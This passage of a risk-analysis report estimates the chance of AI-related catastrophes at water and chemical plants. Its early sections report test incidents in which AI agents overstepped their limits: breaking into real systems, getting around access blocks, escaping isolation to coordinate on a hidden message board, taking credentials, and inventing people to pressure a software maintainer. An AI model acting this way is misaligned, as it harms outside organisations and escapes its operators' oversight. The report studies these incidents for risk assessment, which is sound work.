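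The agent viewed health statistics and internal file names, some of them not public, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing old runs and notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. It also wants to know why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

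Nobody had asked the Medicare agent to attack anything. The other three cases began as hacking exercises, where the agent was supposed to break into something, but not a stranger's computers.

The largest incident was the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got online and pooled their findings on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

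About 700 OpenAI agents took part directly in the attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That figure comes from an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI ran its own inquiry with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

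OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. That was wrong, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The three models behaved differently:

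- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on even after its own written reasoning had identified the system as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

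Anthropic and Irregular investigated together. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

Britain's AISI had a similar problem that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, having deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

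AISI investigated the case itself and found no real-world harm from it. AISI and Anthropic both planned outside reviews by METR, so most of the independent checking in these cases depends on one organisation.

### How much these cases say about a waterworks

AI agents have repeatedly broken into real systems without authorization during tests by more than one developer. None of the public accounts up to early December 2026 describes an agent reaching a water or chemical process. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. He puts the true number at over 80. About half of the disclosed incidents affected an outside party, and he names no water utility or chemical plant among the victims. Some victims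 remain anonymous, so this is good evidence, but not proof, that none was affected.

The test conditions also make the cases a poor guide to what commercial agents would do. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests, and Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked it. Anthropic's argument offers some reassurance to a utility whose contractor uses a commercial agent, but less if the contractor uses a downloaded model without those safeguards.

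The agents were looking for answers to test questions, so they had no reason to disturb a pump. But an agent that scans 9,000 targets could easily come across industrial equipment, since attackers found more than 100 American water systems exposed to the internet that same July. It could then do damage as a side effect. On 4 July, the volume of activity from OpenAI's agents crashed an internal software server that they were using themselves. Many industrial controllers handle unexpected traffic worse than an office server does.

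The way the Hugging Face agents pursued their task is more worrying than the task itself. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer but continued because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would reject it. The attack gained them no extra points. A utility manager can also unknowingly set an impossible target, for example by telling an agent to cut the chemical bill by 30 percent at a plant that has only 10 percent to spare. The agent might respond by changing a setting that its operators had told it to leave alone. That is a guess, but a more reasonable one than it was a year ago.

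The operators were also slow to stop the agents. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier. Staff at a waterworks or chemical plant would have only hours or minutes to respond.

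However, a plant's crew only has to notice that the chlorine reading is wrong or the pump has stopped, not detect the agent responsible. Crews in Minnesota noticed such faults without knowing who had attacked them. The software maintainer in AISI's case also stopped the agent by doing his ordinary job. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

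### AI that plants install on purpose

Most of the AI in water utilities and chemical plants gives advice. It forecasts demand, looks for leaks, predicts pump failures or recommends a dose, and a person decides what to do. Direct control is rarer. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI program operate valves in the distillation section of a chemical plant for 35 days, a job that operators had done by hand. The plant adopted it for regular use the following year. Nobody seems to have published a count of the plants where AI controls equipment directly.

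The Japanese program learned by trial and error in a simulator, and it could adjust only the valves that engineers had connected to it. It could make a bad adjustment, but it couldn't move through the company's network. An agent built on a general-purpose model could do both if someone gave it control of the valves and a network connection.

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from Australia, Britain and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise plants to keep a person involved in important decisions, to be able to return to ordinary control when the AI fails, and to send data to an AI system without giving it access to the controllers. They consider large language models, the kind behind chatbots, almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions. They also warn that staff who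 rely on AI can lose the skill of running a plant without it. Losing that skill would matter a great deal because manual operation limited the damage in the attacks of 2026.

This guidance is voluntary, and a town without the resources to change its default passwords may not follow it closely. But a small town is less likely to buy an AI control system.

There appears to be no public record of an AI model in a water or chemical plant causing a death, a toxic release or contaminated water. The closest evidence comes from other industries. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, the safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove. A harmful chemical dose at a plant would need the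 same combination of a model error, an inattentive person and a missing safety system.

An accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in England shows how large such a failure could be, though it involved no AI. In December 2005 a gauge stuck on a petrol tank, so the control room showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring 43 people and doing about £1 billion of damage. Nobody died, but the damage meets this report's threshold. An AI model reading only that gauge would also have missed the rising level, but one that tracked how much petrol had gone into the tank as well might have detected it. This is one of the better arguments for putting AI in a control room.

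In the invented country, a model that already controls the dosing pump doesn't have to get past a login. Only the crew and the physical limit can stop its dangerous errors, and each fails 1 time in 20, so 1 in 400 of those errors causes a catastrophe. Two dangerous errors nationwide every five years would create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the same as the country's eight attacks a year. If crews have come to trust the model and miss 1 error in 5, the yearly chance rises to 1 in 250. If every dosing pump is too small to do serious harm, no dosing error can cause a catastrophe.

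### The dispute over the word "runaway"

Sceptics object that words like "runaway" and "rogue" make ordinary software errors and careless configuration sound like a machine breaking free. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own incidents, which it considers closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). It found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped investigate the breach there, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more emphasis on OpenAI's monitoring and management.

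In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant. The term describes most of the behaviour in the four cases, since the agents were mainly trying to complete their assigned tasks. It fits some of the Hugging Face agents less well, because they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group.

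Anthropic has a financial interest in blaming the set-up instead of the model, but the facts mostly support that explanation. Its models had false information about where they were, and most of the harm followed from that. The explanation fits the other cases less well. The Medicare agent was blocked from access and found a way around the blocks. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents, and it lists their cheating, their persistence at seemingly impossible tasks and their unauthorized communication among the causes. Even at Anthropic, bad configuration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real.

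The usual reply to the sceptics is that the cause matters less than the effect. People who drink untreated water get just as ill whether an agent misread its instructions or an engineer left a connection open. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, adopts a definition close to this view. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that break the limits their operator set. This can include an agent that exploits a weakness left by human error, or one that moves physical equipment without permission. The definition excludes actions that an outside attacker tricks the agent into taking, which count as misuse here.

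The reply is right about the harm, but the cause matters for prevention. Checking a test environment's internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whereas stopping an agent that searches for a way around a barrier requires different training or a much stronger barrier. "Poor configuration" is also not a reassuring diagnosis for water utilities, because many of them have unrecorded connections and default passwords.

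Some sceptics also think the subject distracts from cruder dangers. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts the alarm over OpenAI's agents, thousands of which had used an obscure German wiki to exchange messages, with two physical attacks on infrastructure in Germany around the same time. Sabotage by people is better documented. That is a reason to put fences and guards first, but it doesn't show that the danger from agents is small.

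### A record less than a year long

Base rates are weaker evidence here than anywhere else in the dispute. The earliest of the four cases dates from April 2026, and the public learned of all of them after mid-July. Even if the record is rounded up to a full year without a catastrophe, the formula that gave an upper bound of about 11 percent for 25 quiet years gives 95 percent for one, which rules out almost nothing.

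Counting incidents per test run instead of per year doesn't help much. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. AISI's figure comes from a single exercise and includes failed attempts, whereas Anthropic's comes from a large review of its cybersecurity tests and counts only successful break-ins. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions against treating AISI's result as a failure rate for commercial AI. Neither figure measures how often an agent working for a utility's contractor would enter the control system without being told to.

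The models are also changing too fast for last year's rate to predict next year's, and the evidence on whether the rate is rising or falling is mixed. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped by itself, which Anthropic finds encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI found the opposite trend while training the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. As a training run went on, agents more often communicated with each other without authorization and more often tried to probe the systems around them.

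AI that controls plant equipment has a longer history than these agents, but only at a few sites, and nobody can calculate an incident rate without a count of sites or operating hours. Better reporting would help, and Eurasia Review proposes shared records of near misses that list the task, the boundary the agent crossed, how people contained it and what followed. NIST, NSA and CISA also define near misses, but their voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. If a waterworks operator corrected a model's dosing error before anyone drank the water, the waterworks would probably record an ordinary equipment fault, if it recorded anything.

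## Combining the estimates into a probability

Analysts often use an event tree to combine separate estimates of attackers' skill, the strength of a plant's protections and the effect of AI on both into the chance of a catastrophe. The tree starts with one event, such as a serious attempt to break in, and branches at each later step depending on whether the attack continues or stops. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents event trees as an established method in safety-critical industries and pairs them with fault trees, which start from the disaster and work backward to the failures that could cause it.

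### Five steps from an attempt to a disaster

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the invented country has 100 serious attempts a year on its water and chemical systems, and 5 percent of the attempts reach a dangerous process, such as chemical dosing or a reactor. In 2 percent of those cases, the intruder knows how to cause harm. The safeguards then fail 5 percent of the time, and 10 percent of the accidents that follow kill 50 or more people. Now suppose AI triples the number of attempts and makes intruders five times as likely to know how to cause harm.

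| Step | Without AI | Cases left per year | With AI | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Reaches a dangerous process | 5% | 5 | 5% | 15 |
| Knows how to cause harm | 2% | 0.1 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Defeats the safeguards | 5% | 0.005 | 5% | 0.075 |
| Kills at least 50 people | 10% | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.0075 |

The annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) without AI and 0.0075 (about 1 in 133) with it. Strictly, the last row gives the average number of catastrophes a year, but for numbers this small that is almost the same as the probability. The country's earlier figure of 1 in 1,000 came from a shorter tree with eight attacks and three protections. Both trees look reasonable, and their results differ only because they use different made-up inputs.

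The tree covers only deaths from attacks by people. It would need separate branches for costly accidents without deaths, like Buncefield, and for deaths caused by a runaway AI agent or a plant's own faulty model.

Each percentage also has to describe only the cases that got through the earlier steps. Suppose 2 of the 100 attempts come from experts who know how to cause harm, and experts get in half the time. One expert then reaches a dangerous process each year. If 4 of the other 98 attempts also get in, 5 percent of attempts still succeed and 2 percent of attackers still know how to cause harm. But multiplying those averages assumes that one in 50 intruders is an expert, when the actual share is one in five. The yearly chance is therefore 0.005, ten times the tree's estimate.

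### Which input matters most

Doubling any one of the five inputs doubles the result. The input that matters most is therefore the one that could be furthest from its assumed value. Here are some invented ranges, with the yearly chance that results when only that input changes:

| Input | Low to high | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 50 to 300 | 0.00025 to 0.0015 |
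| Reaches a dangerous process | 2% to 10% | 0.0002 to 0.001 |
| Knows how to cause harm | 0.4% to 10% | 0.0001 to 0.0025 |
| Defeats the safeguards | 2% to 10% | 0.0002 to 0.001 |
| Kills at least 50 people | 5% to 20% | 0.00025 to 0.001 |

Know-how matters most in this example, because its high value is 25 times its low value. It also has the weakest real evidence, because the published tests of AI on industrial equipment didn't measure it.

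If the safeguards fail half as often, the risk halves whether the true figure for know-how is 0.4 percent or 10 percent. A utility can't control what attackers know, but it can install a smaller dosing pump, so know-how isn't necessarily the best place to spend money.

The historical record is consistent with both versions of the tree, so it can't be used to choose between them. The chance of twenty-five years without a catastrophe is 98.8 percent if the annual probability is 0.0005 and 83 percent if it is 0.0075. Both annual probabilities are far below the upper bound of about 0.12 that the record allows.

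Estimates for the earlier steps are easier to check because those steps happen more often. On these estimates, an intruder who knows how to cause harm would reach a dangerous process about once in ten years without AI and three times every two years with it. The safeguards should stop nearly all of those intruders. Several years without such a near miss would be evidence against the higher figure, long before anyone could test the estimated chance of a catastrophe. But someone would have to recognise the near misses, and staff at a small utility might mistake a competent intruder's failed attempt for an equipment fault.

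### Cox's criticism of the multiplication

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized this kind of arithmetic in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). American agencies were using the formula in the title to decide which infrastructure to protect. It multiplies the chance of an attack (threat) by the chance that the attack succeeds (vulnerability) and the resulting loss (consequence). The event tree does the same multiplication with more factors.

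Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between its parts, as in the example of the experts who succeed half the time. He also argued that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that a defender can't use scores based on them to decide how to divide a budget. His deepest objection was that attackers, unlike storms, look at the defences before choosing a target, so the threat to a site depends partly on how vulnerable it is.

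Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year on two equally dangerous plants, eight on the first and two on the second, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. That makes one success a year on average. The owner of the first plant then spends heavily to cut the chance there to 1 percent. The formula now predicts 0.28 successes a year, a fall of nearly three-quarters. But if the attackers notice and send all ten attempts to the second plant, there is still one success a year on average, now always at the second plant.

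Cox preferred models in which the defender works out how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, then picks the one that makes the attacker's best response least harmful. In the same year, a committee of the US National Research Council made a similar complaint about the government's bioterrorism assessment, which relied on a very large event tree. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until its faults were fixed.

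Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended a role for the older methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that no single method was likely to be enough for such a new subject and that probabilistic analysis could be used alongside models of the attacker's decisions. A probability is a natural way to express a defender's uncertainty about what an attacker will choose. The analyst can also change the defences, estimate the attacker's response and recalculate the tree.

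How much Cox's objection matters also depends on the attacker. The people behind the American water attacks of 2026 seem to have hit whatever was exposed, and such attackers may not notice that one town has a smaller dosing pump than another. A state planning for war would probably study its targets more carefully. Some attackers may give up when their first target becomes harder to attack, in which case protecting it does lower the total.

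A fixed percentage for "defeats the safeguards" is misleading for human attackers because they respond to defences. It could be just as misleading for an AI agent that looks for a way around a barrier, even if nobody intends harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around the blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in this way. The criticism seems not to apply to a model that causes harm by misreading a sensor, because that model isn't choosing the weakest plant.

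So the objection is strongest against using a tree to decide which plant to protect. It is weaker against using one to estimate the national risk roughly and identify which facts would change the estimate, as long as nobody assumes that the inputs will stay the same once defences change.

### SaferAI's nine models

Serious attempts to put numbers on AI-assisted attacks are rare. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research group GovAI, notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking skill might lead to harm. In December 2025, the research non-profit SaferAI produced the most detailed set, nine models that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe at length in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

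Each model covers one type of attacker, target and attack, from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state that steals weapon designs. The yearly loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each successful attempt does. To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI divides the attack into steps from a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does. SaferAI estimates each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded, which partly avoids the mistake of multiplying unrelated averages.

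The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and published reports. They then used scores on two benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, as evidence of what AI could add. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws. An expert might see a task and estimate how likely the attacker is to succeed at the next step if an AI model can solve that task and all the easier ones.

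Expert answers are uncertain, so the researchers asked for a best guess with a low and a high value, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The same method helps with the invented tree. If all five inputs are at the low end of their ranges, the yearly chance is 0.000004. If all are at the high end, it is 0.06, or 15,000 times as high. But the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to be half its middle value as double it. The middle result is then about 0.0005, and 90 percent of the results fall between roughly 0.00005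 and 0.005. A few very high draws pull the average up to about 0.0013, more than double the middle result, a difference that single best guesses don't reveal.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for amateur email fraud. The expected loss fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this fall came from how they produced the estimates. Losses rose again when they assumed an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. That assumption may now be the better guide, given how quickly AI hacking skill advanced in 2026.

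No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. Murray and colleagues divided the increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth, which suits factors that are multiplied together. In the invented tree, know-how grew fivefold and attempts threefold, so under this method know-how would account for about 59 percent of AI's effect and attempts for 41 percent.

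Two of the nine models cover infrastructure. In both, highly capable, state-level attackers cut off electricity, at a mid-sized utility in one model and a very large utility in the other. SaferAI's list of targets groups water systems and chemical plants with energy, but neither model covers those targets, and both measure harm in dollars rather than deaths. A long power cut is a poor stand-in for a toxic release because it doesn't involve stored chemicals, relief valves or people living downwind.

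The infrastructure models also rest on weaker evidence because their estimates of AI's effect came from simulated experts. Human experts estimated that effect for only one of the nine models, which concerned ransomware at smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed the results for implausible numbers. On the ransomware model, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists for infrastructure, the published increases are too small, but nobody has checked whether it does.

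Murray and colleagues list many other limits. Attackers and victims conceal much of what happens, so the estimates for a world without AI rest on poor data. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't improve in response. They also don't treat rare, extreme losses separately, although those losses may account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

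One of these limits matters especially for novices who use AI. SaferAI left out amateur attacks on infrastructure because amateurs usually can't carry them out, and its method works best for attacks that already happen. If there are no such attacks now, multiplying the current number still gives zero, so an analyst would have to estimate without a baseline how many amateurs would try once AI made it possible. Most of the fear about AI and waterworks concerns new attackers of this kind.

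### How to get numbers from experts

When there is too little data, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers. SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method. Its staff approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. Each gave estimates alone, discussed the disagreements in an online meeting, and then gave a second set alone. Working alone makes it harder for a senior or confident person to sway the group, and the discussion helps expose misunderstandings.

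Some misunderstandings remained anyway. One of the nine experts gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks.

SaferAI also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognized that they might be wrong. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations ranging from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaging 0.38. This measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong together.

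In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to test experts' accuracy. Each expert first answers test questions from the same field. The analyst already knows the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges miss about 2 answers, while an expert whose ranges miss 10 is far too confident. Cooke scores each expert on this accuracy and on how narrow the ranges are, because very wide ranges would contain almost every answer but give little information. He multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and an expert with very poor accuracy can get a weight of zero.

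The weights given to the experts can change the combined estimate a lot. Suppose one expert thinks 1 percent of intruders know how to cause harm and another thinks 10 percent. Equal weights give 5.5 percent, which makes the yearly chance in the invented tree about 0.0014. If the first expert gets 90 percent of the weight based on the test questions, the yearly chance falls to 0.0005. If the second expert gets 90 percent instead, it rises to 0.0023.

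In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method against 33 earlier studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and judged the results on the rest. The weighted answers beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness. This is good evidence that weighting helps on questions like the test questions. For AI and water systems, an analyst could ask how many controllers will be exposed online next spring, or whether the next model will complete a certain simulated attack. But an expert who does well on those questions may still be poor at judging an event that happens once in 2,000 years. SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight, so nobody knows which of them deserved more.

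### What the MIT study's percentages measure

In the largest recent survey of this kind, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about much bigger disasters. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. MIT Sloan announced the results in June 2026 in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, and the results drew more attention in July, just after the Hugging Face breach became public.

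For each of 24 risks, the experts who felt qualified spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The published percentage is the average number of points given to the catastrophic level. For cyberattacks and weapons, it was 21 percent if governments and companies did nothing new about AI, with a margin from about 15 to 27.5 percent, and 12 percent if they took practical, affordable precautions. Without those precautions, 18 of the 24 risks scored at least 10 percent.

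A catastrophe in this survey meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the results as a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions". That description is less precise than the question the experts answered, because an outcome could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

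The 21 percent can't serve as an estimate for water and chemical systems. It covers every use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks worldwide, including engineered diseases and autonomous weapons. An accident with 50 deaths would rank in the middle of the survey's scale, at the third level, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. Such an accident is a much narrower event than the survey's category, but its threshold for deaths is far lower, so its probability could be higher or lower than 21 percent. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so the invented country's $50 billion outcome fits neither of the top two levels.

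The average also hides much disagreement. If nine experts say 2 percent and a tenth says 90, the average is almost 11 percent, though no expert gave an estimate near that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, and describe the percentages as a summary of belief, not a measured frequency. Some experts had put themselves forward, so the group may have included more people who were already worried. Each expert rated only the risks they knew best.

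Disagreement among forecasters in an earlier tournament is another reason for caution. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in other fields. The median AI specialist gave about a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuading the other side, hardly narrowed the gap. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but note that the tournament's threshold of about 800 million deaths makes these estimates hard to compare directly with their survey.

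Neither group has a tested record on rare disasters. The superforecasters have a good record, but it comes from questions that resolved within a few years. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI and had been about equally accurate on the questions settled by then. Both groups were careful, and their answers differ by a factor of six, which is a reason to run the calculation with each answer.

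### The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

Better experts would improve the inputs, but the tree might still have the wrong structure. Model uncertainty is the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it matters most when the estimate is very low. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument is sound, whereas the person who relies on it needs the probability overall. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the two are related like this:

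P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

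In the invented country, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the tree is badly wrong, and that the yearly risk in that case is 5 percent:

0.0005 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002975

The total is about 0.003, six times the original 0.0005, and the possibility of error accounts for 84 percent of it. The correction raises the estimate with AI proportionally much less, from 0.0075 to about 0.0096. Under the tree alone, a catastrophe is 15 times as likely with AI as without it, but after the correction it is only about 3 times as likely. The lower ratio assumes that AI does not change the added term, but it could, since attackers with AI might find a route that the analyst missed.

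Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation, and give real examples of each. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An event tree for waterworks could fail in the same way if it had no branch for a contractor sending one bad update to 50 utilities.

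Calculation errors are very common. Ord and colleagues estimate that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of the drugs they give, even though they know lives depend on it. Longer arguments have more chances for error. One safety argument about a particle accelerator took around 30 steps, and if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. That is far higher than the argument's estimate of the yearly risk, which was less than 2 in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

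One objection is that a flawed estimate might be too high as well as too low. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Another objection is that the argument would make any act look dangerous, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping the pencil has no plausible way of causing such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. A chemical plant beside a town is different because it could plausibly kill people.

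The objection that the added figures are guesses is harder to answer. Nobody measured the 5 percent chance that the tree is wrong, or the 5 percent yearly risk if it is. If that second figure is 0.5 percent, the total falls to about 0.0007, hardly more than the original. With a 20 percent chance of error and a 10 percent yearly risk, the total is above 0.02. Someone who wants an alarming number can always get one by choosing these figures to suit. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give the risk if an argument fails.

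But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it treats the chance of error as zero. For water and chemical systems, the guesses have some limits. Physical limits rule out some disasters whatever the tree's estimate, and the record makes a high yearly risk hard to believe. If the yearly risk were 5 percent, the chance of going 25 years without a catastrophe would be only 28 percent. If the analyst chose the 5 percent chance of error before looking at the record, those 25 years should reduce it to about 1.5 percent and the total to 0.0012, which is about 2.4 times the tree's figure instead of six. The reduction is justified only if conditions are much the same as in those 25 years, and it helps little with the version that includes AI.

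A second estimate that uses different methods would help more. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 1 in 400 chance that both are wrong, and the total probability falls to about 0.0006. Ord and colleagues recommend repeating estimates this way, and also having a separate team try to show that the danger is real. Two event trees with inputs from the same nine experts wouldn't be independent. An engineer's inspection of what each plant can physically do, without any estimate of who might attack it, would be much closer to independent.

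## Deciding how much weight a small probability deserves

Someone who accepts that a catastrophe has a 1 in 133 chance of happening each year still has to decide how much to spend now to guard against it. The loss almost certainly won't come this year, and the same money might do more good elsewhere.

### What the expected loss comes to

The event tree for the invented country gave a yearly chance of a catastrophe of 0.0005 without AI and 0.0075 with it. Suppose each catastrophe costs $10 billion, a rounder figure than the earlier $5.9 billion. The expected loss is then $5 million a year without AI and $75 million with it, so AI adds $70 million.

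If AI added $70 million a year to expected losses in the United States, spending that much on prevention would be worthwhile only if it removed all the added risk. Divided equally among the country's roughly 152,000 water systems, the money would come to about $460 a year each, so a severe scenario does not necessarily justify a large budget. But equal shares would be a poor way to spend it, since most of these systems are too small for a disaster that severe. If 500 large waterworks and chemical plants carry nearly all the risk, each could get $140,000 a year, which could pay for an engineer.

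The $10 billion has to include deaths, which requires putting a dollar value on each life. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use the common American figure of $6 million to $7 million, and mention a government-commissioned study that doubled it for victims of terrorism. At $7 million a life, 50 deaths count as $350 million, and it takes about 1,400 deaths to reach $10 billion. An outbreak as large as Milwaukee's with Walkerton's death rate would come fairly close to that total. Bhopal's 3,800 immediate deaths would count as about $27 billion, compared with the $470 million that Union Carbide paid.

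Rare, extreme outcomes can still change the total. If one catastrophe in a hundred costs $1 trillion and the rest cost $10 billion each, the average cost rises to $19.9 billion and the expected loss with AI roughly doubles, from $75 million to $149 million. About half of the $149 million comes from an outcome that would happen about once in 13,000 years.

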